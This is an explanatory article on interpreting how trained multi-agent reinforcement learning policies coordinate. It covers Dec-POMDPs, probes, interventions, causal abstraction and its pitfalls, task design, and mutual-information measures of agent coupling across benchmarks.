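# Explaining how black-box reinforcement learning policies coordinate

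## Policies, hidden states and why trained agents are hard to read

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, such as a game or a simulated warehouse. A training algorithm adjusts each agent according to a numerical score, called the reward. The agents often learn to coordinate, meaning that they choose actions that fit together and earn more reward than if each agent ignored the others. They divide up work, keep out of each other's way and adapt to partners. What they learn is stored in neural networks as long lists of numbers that no person chose, so anyone who wants to know how the coordination works has to recover it from those numbers. Few people have tried, and Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement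 Learning*, called interpretability work on such agents "anecdotal".

### One agent, one time step

An agent's policy is the learned function that turns what the agent observes, and any memory it has, into an action. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies for simulated predators and prey in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, and one of their prey serves as an example here.

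At the start of each time step, the prey receives its observation, a list of numbers giving its own position, velocity and heading, followed by the relative positions and headings of the nearest predators and the nearest other prey. The list has room for six of each, with zeros in any empty places. These numbers enter a three-layer neural network, 64 units wide. Each unit in the hidden layers multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The network outputs two numbers, one for turning and one for accelerating. The simulator then moves every agent, checks for collisions and assigns rewards. A prey that a predator has hit gets minus one, the predator gets plus one, and every agent gets a small penalty for moving.

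During training a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple version of the comparison that drives learning:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and the algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make that action more likely in that situation. If δ is negative, the algorithm makes it less likely. The trained policy is the result of a very large number of these small changes.

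The prey's network is feed-forward: the numbers pass through once and leave nothing behind, so the same observation always produces the same output. A recurrent network keeps something from one step to the next. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the plainest kind:

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

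The new input is x_t, the matrices W_h and W_x hold the weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The list h_t is the hidden state. The network computes its output from h_t, then carries h_t into the next step as the new h_{t−1}. Suppose an agent's partner has just walked behind a wall. A feed-forward policy has no record of the partner, but a recurrent one can still act on where the partner was heading if training has led it to keep some of that information in the hidden state. Amato describes this state as an abstraction of the agent's history, and warns that when agents see only part of their world, policies without memory can do arbitrarily worse than policies with it.

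### Several agents, one reward

The usual formal model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent picks its own action, and "partially observable" means that agents may not see the whole state of the environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Amato writes the model as the tuple ⟨I, S, {A_i}, T, R, {O_i}, O, H, γ⟩. The right-hand column below applies it to two imaginary warehouse robots.

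| Symbol | Meaning | Two robots in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | robot 1 and robot 2 |
| S | the possible states of the environment | where both robots and all the boxes are |
| A_i | the actions open to agent i | move, lift, put down |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a turns state s into s′ | a heavy box rises only if both robots lift |
| R(s, a) | the single reward that all agents share | one point per box delivered |
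| O_i | the observations agent i can receive | images from robot i's camera |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of joint observation o after a has led to s′ | a shelf may hide the other robot |
| H, γ | the number of steps, and the discount on later reward | an episode of 200 steps |

Let τ_i stand for everything agent i has observed and done so far. Its own policy is then π_i(a_i | τ_i), the probability that it chooses action a_i given that history. The joint policy is the policies of all the agents taken together:

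π(a | τ) = π_1(a_1 | τ_1) × π_2(a_2 | τ_2) × … × π_n(a_n | τ_n)

The multiplication signs imply that nothing passes between the agents at the moment of choice. If two robots take hold of opposite ends of the same box, the explanation is either in what each has already observed or in weights that training fitted to one another beforehand.

The most common arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution. While the agents learn, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. In the main policy-gradient version, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), one central critic estimates value for the whole team, and the algorithm uses it to update a separate actor, or policy network, for each agent.

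The critic plays no part in choosing actions. In a second task, where robots spread out to fill a star or a letter B, Mi and colleagues mapped the critic's estimates across the arena and found that the high values moved from the centre of the shape to its edge as the centre filled up. This is good evidence of which positions training had come to favour, but we would need evidence from the actor to tell whether it computes anything similar.

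### Two senses of "black box"

People call these policies black boxes, but the term has two meanings. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model may be a black box because it is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it, or because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend. A model can meet one condition without the other. For example, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions secret software that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, though its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated.

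Researchers usually have the weights of the agents they train on their own disks, but the agents are still hard to understand. A recurrent network with 128 units, the size that Huang and colleagues trained, has 128 × 128 = 16,384 recurrent weights. Anybody can print them out, but that won't explain why the agent turned left. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that nothing literally prevents us from looking inside such a system, yet it remains hard to know how it is programmed, and that knowing what it represents would probably help more than knowing any single weight. Anybody explaining coordination from the inside faces this problem even with full access to the network. A network can also be a black box because somebody withholds it, but that problem is solved by providing access.

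### Why open weights do not explain behaviour

The reward specifies a result and leaves the method open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The prey are a small example. In an arena without edges they learned to align their headings, and they also drew closer together when predators were present. In a walled arena they swirled. No term in the reward refers to neighbours or grouping. It does penalise a unit of turning ten times as heavily as a unit of acceleration, which may well favour the straight paths that make a flock look orderly, but nobody could have inferred the flocking from the reward.

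Another obstacle is that the units of a network rarely correspond to separate ideas. A single unit often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such a unit polysemantic. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. For example, two units can represent three features if "partner nearby" sets them to (1, 0), "door open" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "box heavy" to (−0.5, −0.87), and only one feature is active at a time. The pair of numbers then identifies the active feature, but someone who watches only the first unit sees −0.5 for both an open door and a heavy box and cannot tell them apart. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right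 or merely useful. Much of the evidence for it comes from image and language models, so whether it applies to a small control policy has to be checked in each case.

The weights don't have a unique form either. Swapping two units in a recurrent layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's computation unchanged. For 128 units, the number of possible reorderings has 216 digits. Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks of memory, comparison, rhythm and navigation, stopping each at a comparable error. The networks' weights differed even after correcting for reordering, as did their internal dynamics, and the networks behaved differently when the experimenters doubled the length of a trial or a delay. Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike but the weights less alike, which suggests that the dynamics are the better place to look for general patterns.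 The study used single networks that learned from correct answers. Whether teams that learn from reward vary more is a separate question, though it would be surprising if they varied less.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same kind of variety and concludes that only repeated training runs can separate a robust mechanism from an accident of one run. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) holds the behaviour fixed and finds that it has no unique explanation. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce the behaviour, and several different algorithms could each match the network's internal states. Retraining does not resolve this ambiguity, and how much an explanation must do to be preferred over its rivals is a question about standards of evidence.

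Memory also makes trained agents hard to read. In a recurrent agent, each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the cause of an action may lie many steps in the past, and two identical observations may lead to different actions. The number of possible observation histories grows quickly with the length of the episode. By Amato's formula, an agent with only two possible observations per step can meet 7 different histories in an episode of three steps, 1,023 in one of ten, and a 31-digit number in one of a hundred. Most of these never occur, and the hidden state cannot distinguish them all anyway, so it is an open question which differences between histories any given agent preserves. Tools for tracing computation are weak in this area. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for finding circuits, the working sub-parts of a network, explain one output of a language model at a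 time and struggle with behaviour that unfolds over many.

Finally, the policy comes with no explanation in words. The prey's network outputs only a turn and an acceleration. When cooperating agents do come with verbal explanations, someone has usually generated them afterwards. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Boggess and colleagues that builds an abstract summary of the agents' policies and uses it to answer questions about when the agents take a given action or why they do not. Such a summary can describe behaviour usefully and accurately without any connection to the computation inside the networks. Rudin prefers to call approximations of this sort summaries of predictions, and would rather people built readable models from the start. Even an ideal translator might fail, because some of what a network represents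 may have no ready name in any human language.

### What other agents add

Everything so far applies to a single agent. The first complication with several agents is that each agent's inputs depend on what the others do. The transition function T takes the joint action, so when one agent swerves, its partner observes something different a step later and reacts, which changes what the first agent observes next. An experimenter who alters one agent and watches the team therefore sees the effect of the change mixed up with every agent's response to it. Mi and colleagues avoided this by placing a virtual prey in the arena, invisible to the real agents, and recording what the policy would do at each position. However, their map shows responses at a single moment and leaves out how the agents keep reacting to one another.

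That loop can carry information even when agents have no channel for messages. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained pursuers that saw only each other's positions to catch a faster evader. His teams could still catch it when moving at half its speed, while the other methods he tested failed below four-fifths of its speed. The successful teams exchanged up to 0.375 bits per time step, by his measure of how much one pursuer's position influenced another's action, and they exchanged more as lower speeds made the task harder. A pursuer's movement is therefore both an action and a signal, and the network's output does not distinguish the two.

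Agents also adapt to each other while they learn. Each agent's environment includes other learners whose policies keep changing, so an action that worked early in training may fail later even if the task stays the same. This can make training unstable. When all agents receive the same shared reward, training can also settle into a pattern where one agent does the work and another, which researchers call a lazy agent, contributes little, even if the team score is high.

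Agents may settle on an arbitrary way of coordinating. Two robots meeting in a corridor, for example, might earn a reward of 1 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left, and 0 otherwise. There are two perfect joint policies, and the task gives no reason to choose between them. A pair that trains together will drift into one or the other, depending on its random starting weights and early luck. This becomes its convention, an arbitrary way of acting that works because the partner's way fits it. If a robot from a right-hand pair meets one from a left-hand pair, they block each other every time, even though both were faultless in training. Amato notes that designers face the same difficulty, because agents that solve a task separately need some extra coordination to arrive at the same policy, even when the task is fully visible. A pair keeps right because of its particular training history, which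 can't be worked out from the reward or the environment, so a correct account of one team may be false of the next team trained on the same task.

Researchers mostly study the inside of such networks with tools borrowed from research on language and image models. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property, such as the partner's next move, from a network's activations. An intervention is a change to activations, weights, observations or partners, made to test its effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope these features will separate what single units mix together.

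## What an explanation of coordination has to show

A team's score is poor evidence of how it coordinates, because very different mechanisms can produce the same score. An invented game with two doors illustrates this.

### Two agents and two doors

In each round, two agents each go through a door, left or right. Both earn 1 if they take different doors and 0 if they collide at the same one. A light overhead points left in half the rounds and right in the others. At least four joint policies never collide:

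- Fixed roles: agent A always goes left and agent B always goes right.
- Visible light: the light is on while the agents move. A goes where it points and B takes the other door.
- Remembered light: the light flashes and goes out some steps before the agents move. They follow the same rule, so each has to carry the direction in its hidden state.
- Watching: A moves first and picks a door at random. B watches and takes the free one.

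All four pairs get the maximum score. Door choices reveal the pair with fixed roles, because its A never goes right, but they don't distinguish the other three pairs, where A goes left half the time and B takes the other door. Information measures can extract more from such records, but replacing a partner is more direct.

Suppose an experimenter replaces an agent's partner with one that always goes left. An agent whose fixed role is to go left collides in every round. An agent that follows the light collides in half of them, because the light sends it left half the time. An agent that watches its partner never collides, provided the new partner moves first.

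| Agent tested | Collisions with a partner that always goes left | Collisions with a partner that always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role, left | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed role, right | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the visible light | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the remembered light | 50% | 50% |
| Watches and takes the free door | 0% | 0% |
| Moves first, at random | 50% | 50% |

Testing with a single replacement partner is not enough to tell the agents apart. An agent whose fixed role is right never collides with a partner that always goes left, so it looks just like the watching agent until it meets a partner that always goes right. The random mover and the light followers get the same results as each other with both partners, so the experimenter has to change the light to distinguish them. If the light points left for a hundred rounds, the random mover still uses both doors and a light follower uses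 only one. If the light goes dark just before the agents move, an agent that remembers the flash still picks the correct door, while one that needs to see the light can't.

### Inferring, signalling and planning

Real tasks allow richer mechanisms, such as partner inference. Suppose the agents move at the same time, play many rounds, and sometimes meet partners with a favourite door. An agent could estimate the favourite from the early rounds and then avoid it. Paired with the partner that always goes left, it would collide a few times and then stop. This evidence of partner inference would appear in the collision rate for each round but not in the average over all rounds.

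The agents might also coordinate by signalling. A might take half a step towards its door before either agent commits, and B might respond to the half-step. If a replacement partner made no such movement, B would have no signal to respond to and would collide with it, even though B adapts perfectly to partners that signal. A high collision rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores its partner.

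In joint planning, each agent uses what both can see to work out a good pair of actions for the team, then does its own part. The plan might be that whoever is nearer the left door takes it. The agents don't need to signal each other, but joint planning fails with any partner that follows a different plan. A planning agent collides with the partner that always goes left whenever its plan assigns it the left door.

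*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) introduces two training methods, each based on a guess about what helps agents coordinate. In TeamReg, each agent's network has extra outputs that predict its teammates' actions from its own observation, and training favours agents that predict well and are predictable. In CoachReg, a separate "coach" network receives every agent's observation during training and picks one of several sub-policies for the whole team. Each agent learns to make the same pick from its own observation, and the coach is not used after training. In the paper's experiments, CoachReg consistently improved performance, while TeamReg helped on some tasks and could harm performance on tasks with opponents.

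Both methods can mislead someone explaining the trained agents. A TeamReg agent is designed to predict its teammates' actions, but the predictions come from separate outputs, and its own choice of action might not depend on them. CoachReg agents switch sub-policies together because each has recognised the same situation, so they resemble the pair that follows the visible light, except that they respond to some feature of the game instead.

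Roy and colleagues define coordination as one agent's behaviour being "informed by the behavior of another agent", which excludes agents that act independently. By that definition, the agents with fixed roles don't coordinate, and arguably neither do the agents that follow a light. A wider definition, any fit between agents' behaviour that earns extra reward, includes both groups. It is more useful here because it doesn't assume where the fit comes from, which the explanation has to show.

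### The path from one agent to another

If one agent responds to another, the influence travels along a path:

partner's hidden state → partner's action → environment → own observation → own hidden state → own action

A study of one agent's network covers only how observation affects hidden state and how hidden state affects action, which are the last two steps in the path from the partner to the agent. It leaves out how the partner's network produced the partner's action, how that action changed the environment, and how much of the change reached the agent's sensors. The whole path is also only half of the loop, because the partner reacts to the agent too.

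These omissions matter because an agent's hidden state can come to match its partner's behaviour in other ways. In the remembered-light pair, the light determines both agents' doors, so a probe on A's hidden state could predict B's door perfectly even though nothing has passed from B to A. Replacing B with the partner that always goes left reveals this, because the probe is then correct only half the time. A probe on the watching agent, read after the partner has moved, stays correct.

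Agents can also come to coordinate through training. Training fitted the two fixed roles to each other before the game began, so no record of a single round would show it happening. Agents that share weights are connected even more closely, and Poupart and colleagues suggest treating parameter sharing as a form of communication in latent space, that is, through the networks' internal representations. This is a reasonable way to think about how the agents learn. But during a round, shared weights carry no information about what the partner is doing, so an explanation should distinguish them from signals.

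### Six claims and the evidence for them

People who study these agents make claims of very different strength, and it's easy to slide from one to the next. From weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agents coordinate | The team earns more than it does when something breaks the fit between its members, such as a partner from another training run |
| The network holds information about the partner | A probe predicts some fact about the partner in episodes it was not trained on, and beats a probe on an untrained network |
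| The information comes from observing the partner | It changes when only the partner changes, and disappears when the partner is hidden |
| The policy uses the information | Changing it inside the network changes the action as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour alone |
| A known computation forms and uses it | A stated algorithm, tied to particular activations or weights, matches the network under interventions |
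| The account predicts behaviour with new partners | Predictions written down beforehand come true for partners that played no part in building the account |

Even the weakest claim depends on the baseline used for comparison. One common baseline shuffles A's choices between rounds. This cuts the success rate of a light-following pair to 50% but doesn't change that of the pair with fixed roles, because A makes the same choice every round. To see that the fixed roles fit each other, the experimenter has to pair agents from separate training runs, some of which will have produced the opposite convention.

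Establishing one of these claims does not establish the ones before it. The agent that remembers the light holds information that predicts its partner's door, and it uses that information: reversing the stored direction makes it go through the other door. A study that went straight from a successful probe to a successful intervention would probably report, wrongly, that the agent keeps track of its partner rather than the light.

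Predictions can also succeed without any knowledge of the network. The rule "takes the free door" predicts everything the watching agent does in this game, and anyone could find it by observing the agent. A prediction supports an account of the agent's internals only if it concerns behavior that the simple rule gets wrong or doesn't cover.

Mistakes are a good source of such predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a partner walks up to the left door, turns at the last moment and goes right. If the watching agent's hidden state still encodes the left door as taken, and the agent goes right and collides with its partner, then the error in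 its hidden state led to the collision.

An exact description of the network would include this collision as one more thing the network does, and nothing in it would count as a mistake. To call the collision a mistake, we have to prefer describing the network as imperfectly following a simpler algorithm. One argument for this is that the simpler algorithm may be a better guide to what the system will do in other situations.

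### Causal abstraction

If a known computation forms and uses the information, then the network runs a certain algorithm. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of what it means for a network to run an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that sets its value based on other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. An algorithm is also a causal model, but it has fewer variables and a person can understand it.

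L is the network and H is the algorithm. An intervention i fixes some variables at chosen values, overriding their mechanisms. L_i is the network under that intervention, and Solve(L_i) is the list of values all its variables take when it runs.

An alignment ties the algorithm to the network. It sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one group Π_X for each variable X of the algorithm, with a leftover group for anything the algorithm ignores. It also includes a translation π_X from the values in each group to a value of X. Together these give a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on whole groups to interventions on the algorithm's variables. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

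τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

The equation means that we get the same outcome whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone guarantees only that the two models agree under matching interventions. The alignment also specifies where in the network each variable is.

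The translations may be undefined for activations that never occur in practice, so experimenters take their values from real runs. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a source input s and record the activations in Π_X. Then they run it on a base input b, with those activations fixed at the recorded values. They do the same to X in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the outputs match:

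IIA = Pr over (b, s) [ output of L on b with Π_X taken from s = output of H on b with X taken from s ]

The procedure is activation patching with an algorithm's prediction to compare it against.

For example, the watching agent might also have to run when a bell rings and walk when it doesn't. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the door the partner takes and one for the bell. In the base run, the partner goes left and the bell is silent, so the agent walks right. In the source run, the partner goes right and the bell rings, so the agent runs left. If the experimenter has found the activations that represent the partner's door and copies only those from the source run into the base run, the agent should walk left.

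Four possible inputs give sixteen pairs of base and source. With the correct group of activations, all sixteen match. If the experimenter moves the entire hidden state, the agent copies what it did in the source run and moves at the wrong pace in eight pairs. If the chosen activations are irrelevant, the agent does what it would have done anyway and chooses the wrong door in eight pairs, so both errors score 50%. Without the bell, moving the entire hidden state would have scored 100% and shown almost nothing, so the algorithm needs at least one other variable that the intervention is supposed to leave alone.

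Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of units. Experimenters therefore apply a reversible map φ to the activations, exchange values in the new coordinates, and map the result back. Distributed alignment search learns φ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the exchanges produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Its standard test is hierarchical equality, in which a network receives two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find sets of single units that held these intermediate answers, but they did find them after rotating the activations.

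### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Distributed alignment search trains the map to pass the test, so a pass may result more from the map than from the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. These are that the possible inputs are countable, different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, every layer's activations can be set to produce any output, the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and the network solves the task.

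This works because every layer retains everything about the input if no two inputs produce the same activations, so a flexible enough map can read any variable from a layer, even one the network never computes. And if the layer has a setting that produces each possible output, the map can carry out the algorithm itself by sending every exchange to a setting that produces what the algorithm predicts. The proof may not apply to some small control policies, because a layer that turns negative sums into zeros can give different inputs the same activations, but it would be unwise to rely on this exception.

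The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. Flexible maps scored above 80% on a small hierarchical equality network before any training. The team also tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Flexible maps scored close to 100% on models with random weights, so a near-perfect score does not show that a network has learned anything.

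This problem has limits. One of the three algorithms for hierarchical equality, which merely copies the first object and then computes the answer, stayed near 50% with every map tested, probably because the maps were too small. More importantly, the maps failed on the language models when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Linear maps did well only as the model itself learned the task. The researchers admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis, and recommend using them where there is independent reason to think the network encodes its variables linearly. Otherwise, one has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

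Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. Suppose an agent's hidden state differs between red and blue partners, although the policy ignores colour, and changing the state along a different direction moves the agent from the left door to the right. If a map joins these two directions, an exchange between a red run and a blue run will switch the agent's door, and the agent will appear to choose doors by colour.

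For example, researchers had proposed that a language model doing two-digit addition stores a variable for whether to carry the one. A linear map located such a variable, and exchanging its value changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as removing two dimensions at random. The supposed carry variable could control the answer, but this result is strong evidence that accuracy hardly depends on it. It isn't proof, because networks can sometimes make up for a missing part.

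The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues accepts the original proof in its reply. It argues that any map satisfying the definition gives real control over the network, which is enough to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that checks the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects without checking the second pair separately. Comparing the first check with the final answer still recovers the missing check, so the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm under a suitable map.

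They argue that such a map may lack explanatory value. People usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. A child who really compares the two pairs should still succeed when arrows replace faces.

This is a good answer, but it means that an interchange score alone no longer establishes that anyone knows the computation, and much of the evidence must come from predictions about new cases. For coordinating agents, the obvious new cases are new partners. A researcher can fit the map on runs with some partners and test it on runs with others, which is the same check that the maps failed when the names in the sentences changed. The researcher can also repeat the analysis on an untrained policy with the same architecture, and remove the supposed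 variable to see whether normal play suffers. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds that intervening on several variables at once can catch interactions that single exchanges miss, but that no such safeguard fully excludes contrived maps. There will not always be one correct map to find, because a given network and algorithm can have several valid alignments, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes.

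### One agent or the whole team?

We still have to decide what the algorithm should describe, because coordination could be a question about individual agents or about the team. Poupart and colleagues list some questions that researchers can study one agent at a time, such as biases and how a decision breaks down into parts, and others that concern the team, such as which agents form a group and how much each contributes.

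The best argument for describing each agent separately is that each one acts alone once training is over, so there is no joint computation to explain except what passes through the environment. A description of one agent also still applies when its partners change. If we know that B takes whichever door is free, we know what B will do with partners it has never met, but we can't learn this from a description of A and B as a pair once A is gone.

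The best argument for describing the team as a whole is that what we want to explain may not be in any one agent. Suppose one agent always goes left and the other always goes right. The first agent's network might ignore its input, and we could understand every weight in it without knowing why the two never collide, because that depends on the other agent going right. Agents may also store information outside their networks. If agent A stands near a door to mark it as taken, its position is the memory, and a search through both agents' hidden states might not find it.

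Causal abstraction can treat the whole team as one system. The low-level model then includes both networks and the simulator, and using a separate copy for each time step removes the loop between the agents. An experimenter can replace part of the partner's hidden state with its value from another run and check whether the first agent's later actions change as the proposed algorithm predicts. This tests the entire path between the agents. However, the model is much larger, so there are many more possible maps between it and the algorithm, and a contrived map is more likely to pass the test. Shared activity in the two networks is weaker evidence of coordination, because a light that both agents see would produce it too.

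Explaining the individual agents first seems better, provided that someone then combines the accounts. Each account states what an agent does given what it observes. Running the accounts together in the simulator, in place of the networks, should reproduce the team's successes and its collisions. "Always left" and "always right" pass this test easily, but they don't explain how training assigned the roles. If agents following the accounts collide where the real agents do not, at least one account is wrong or omits something the real agents respond to.

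## Choosing a task and testing behaviour first

Before trying to explain how an agent keeps track of its partner, researchers should check that the task is hard to solve without tracking the partner. Otherwise, they may search the network for an ability that the agent didn't need to learn.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) shows how easy this is to miss. In this popular set of simulated battles, each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, so winning seemed to require agents to watch and respond to one another. *SMACv2* (2022) tested this with policies that received only the agent's number and the time step, and so could not react to anything in the battle. They did significantly worse overall than policies with normal observations, but they performed well on a range of maps by following a fixed schedule of actions. There were only four maps on which agents could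 not learn a good policy this way.

The same work introduced a new version of the challenge, with more randomness, so that agents could not succeed by following a timetable. But on that version, *AgentMixer* (2024) found that policies with a partial view did about as well as policies that saw the full state. Either the hidden information matters little there, or agents can work it out from what they see.

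### Designing a task that needs coordination

A suitable task gives one agent information that its partner needs and can't see. If only A could see the light in the two-door game, B could learn about it only from A's behaviour. When both agents see everything relevant, each can work out its own part alone, and there may be no influence between them to explain.

Partners should also differ in ways the agent can't predict before the episode starts. An agent that always plays with the same partner can encode that partner's habits in its weights, as the agents with fixed roles do, so it has no reason to watch the partner. If some partners favour one landmark and some another, the agent has to find out which kind of partner it has. The difference should appear only in the partner's behaviour. If the partner's colour or starting position also reveals it, the agent can learn to rely on that instead.

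Whether the agent needs memory depends on when it sees evidence about its partner. A feed-forward policy can handle a partner whose intentions are visible at every step. To make an agent store something about its partner, the experimenter has to show the evidence early and remove it before the agent must act on it. Training a feed-forward policy on the same task tests whether memory is needed. If this policy gets as much reward as the recurrent one, the agent doesn't need to store information about its partner, although its hidden state may still contain some.

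These choices make the mechanism more likely to exist, so a result from a purpose-built task shows what training can produce but is weak evidence of how often ordinary tasks produce it.

### The problem with shared weights

The last design choice is to give each agent its own network. Many researchers use a single network for all agents so that every agent's experience improves the same weights, but this parameter sharing makes claims about partner models hard to test.

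Suppose two warehouse robots share a policy network and each heads for the nearest box. They stand side by side, so their observations are almost identical. A probe on robot 1's activations predicts robot 2's next move very accurately, but those activations may represent only where robot 1 is going. Robot 2 goes the same way because it runs the same weights on nearly the same input, so the probe can be accurate even if neither robot has any information about the other.

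Working out what you would do in your partner's place is a good way to predict your partner, especially if you both have the same network. A shared network might do this, but the probe would succeed whether it did or not. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter can replace robot 2 with one that heads for the farthest box. If robot 1 learns about partners by observing them, its activations should come to predict the farthest box after a while, but if they represent only robot 1's own plan, they will continue to indicate the nearest one.

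Separate weights remove the most direct form of this problem, but agents may have other things in common. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained pairs of simulated predators on a grid, storing values in tables instead of neural networks. When several actions had equal value, one version of the program always chose the first on its list, a move to the right. In all 12 combinations of learning method and setting, these predators showed more dependence between their moves than predators that broke ties at random, but they never passed the study's test for coordination. Exact ties are rare in neural networks, so this artefact may not occur there, but other defaults in the code could have a similar effect.

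### Measuring what actions depend on

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined how often 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks meet these conditions. They trained agents with two versions of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In IPPO, each agent has its own critic, while in MAPPO, a central critic serves the team. They used both feed-forward and recurrent policies, gave every agent its own weights, and repeated training with 10 random seeds.

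Their measures use mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X when Z is already known. A fair coin toss carries one bit. In the formulas below, a_{i,t} is agent i's action at step t, o_{i,t} is its observation at that step, h_{i,t} is its memory of earlier steps, and τ_{i,t−1} is everything it observed and did through step t−1.

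History–action relevance (HAR) measures how much an agent's memory adds to its current observation in predicting its action:

HAR = I(h_{i,t}; a_{i,t} | o_{i,t})

Private information flow (PIF) measures how much agent i's history and current observation add to agent j's own in predicting what j does:

PIF(i→j) = I(τ_{i,t−1}, o_{i,t}; a_{j,t} | τ_{j,t−1}, o_{j,t})

Action–action coupling (AA) measures how much the two agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other beyond what their current observations explain:

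AA = I(a_{i,t}; a_{j,t} | o_{i,t}, o_{j,t})

Directed action information (DAI) measures how much agent i's past adds to agent j's past in predicting j's present action, averaged over an episode of T steps:

DAI(i→j) = (1/T) Σ_t I(τ_{i,t−1}; a_{j,t} | τ_{j,t−1})

Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty remaining once the conditioning variables are known, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In practice, they replace the full history with a recurrent network's hidden state or, for a feed-forward policy, a window of recent steps.

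Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be above zero even when the variables are independent. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recomputed every measure. Shuffling preserves how often an agent takes each action but removes the actions' relationship to everything else. They counted a property as present if the measure exceeded the mean of the shuffled values, taking the highest result across agents and training set-ups.

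### What the 37 scenarios needed

HAR exceeded its shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, so some trained agents in every scenario acted in ways that their history helped to predict. In only 16 did recurrent policies earn significantly more than feed-forward ones. The other measures varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Significant gain from memory | PIF present | AA present | DAI present |
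|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (particles that move to landmarks) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1 (battles on SMAC maps) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2 (battles in the style of SMACv2) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robots with several agents sharing one body) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (cooks who see the whole kitchen) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
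| Overcooked V2 (cooks with hidden information) | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
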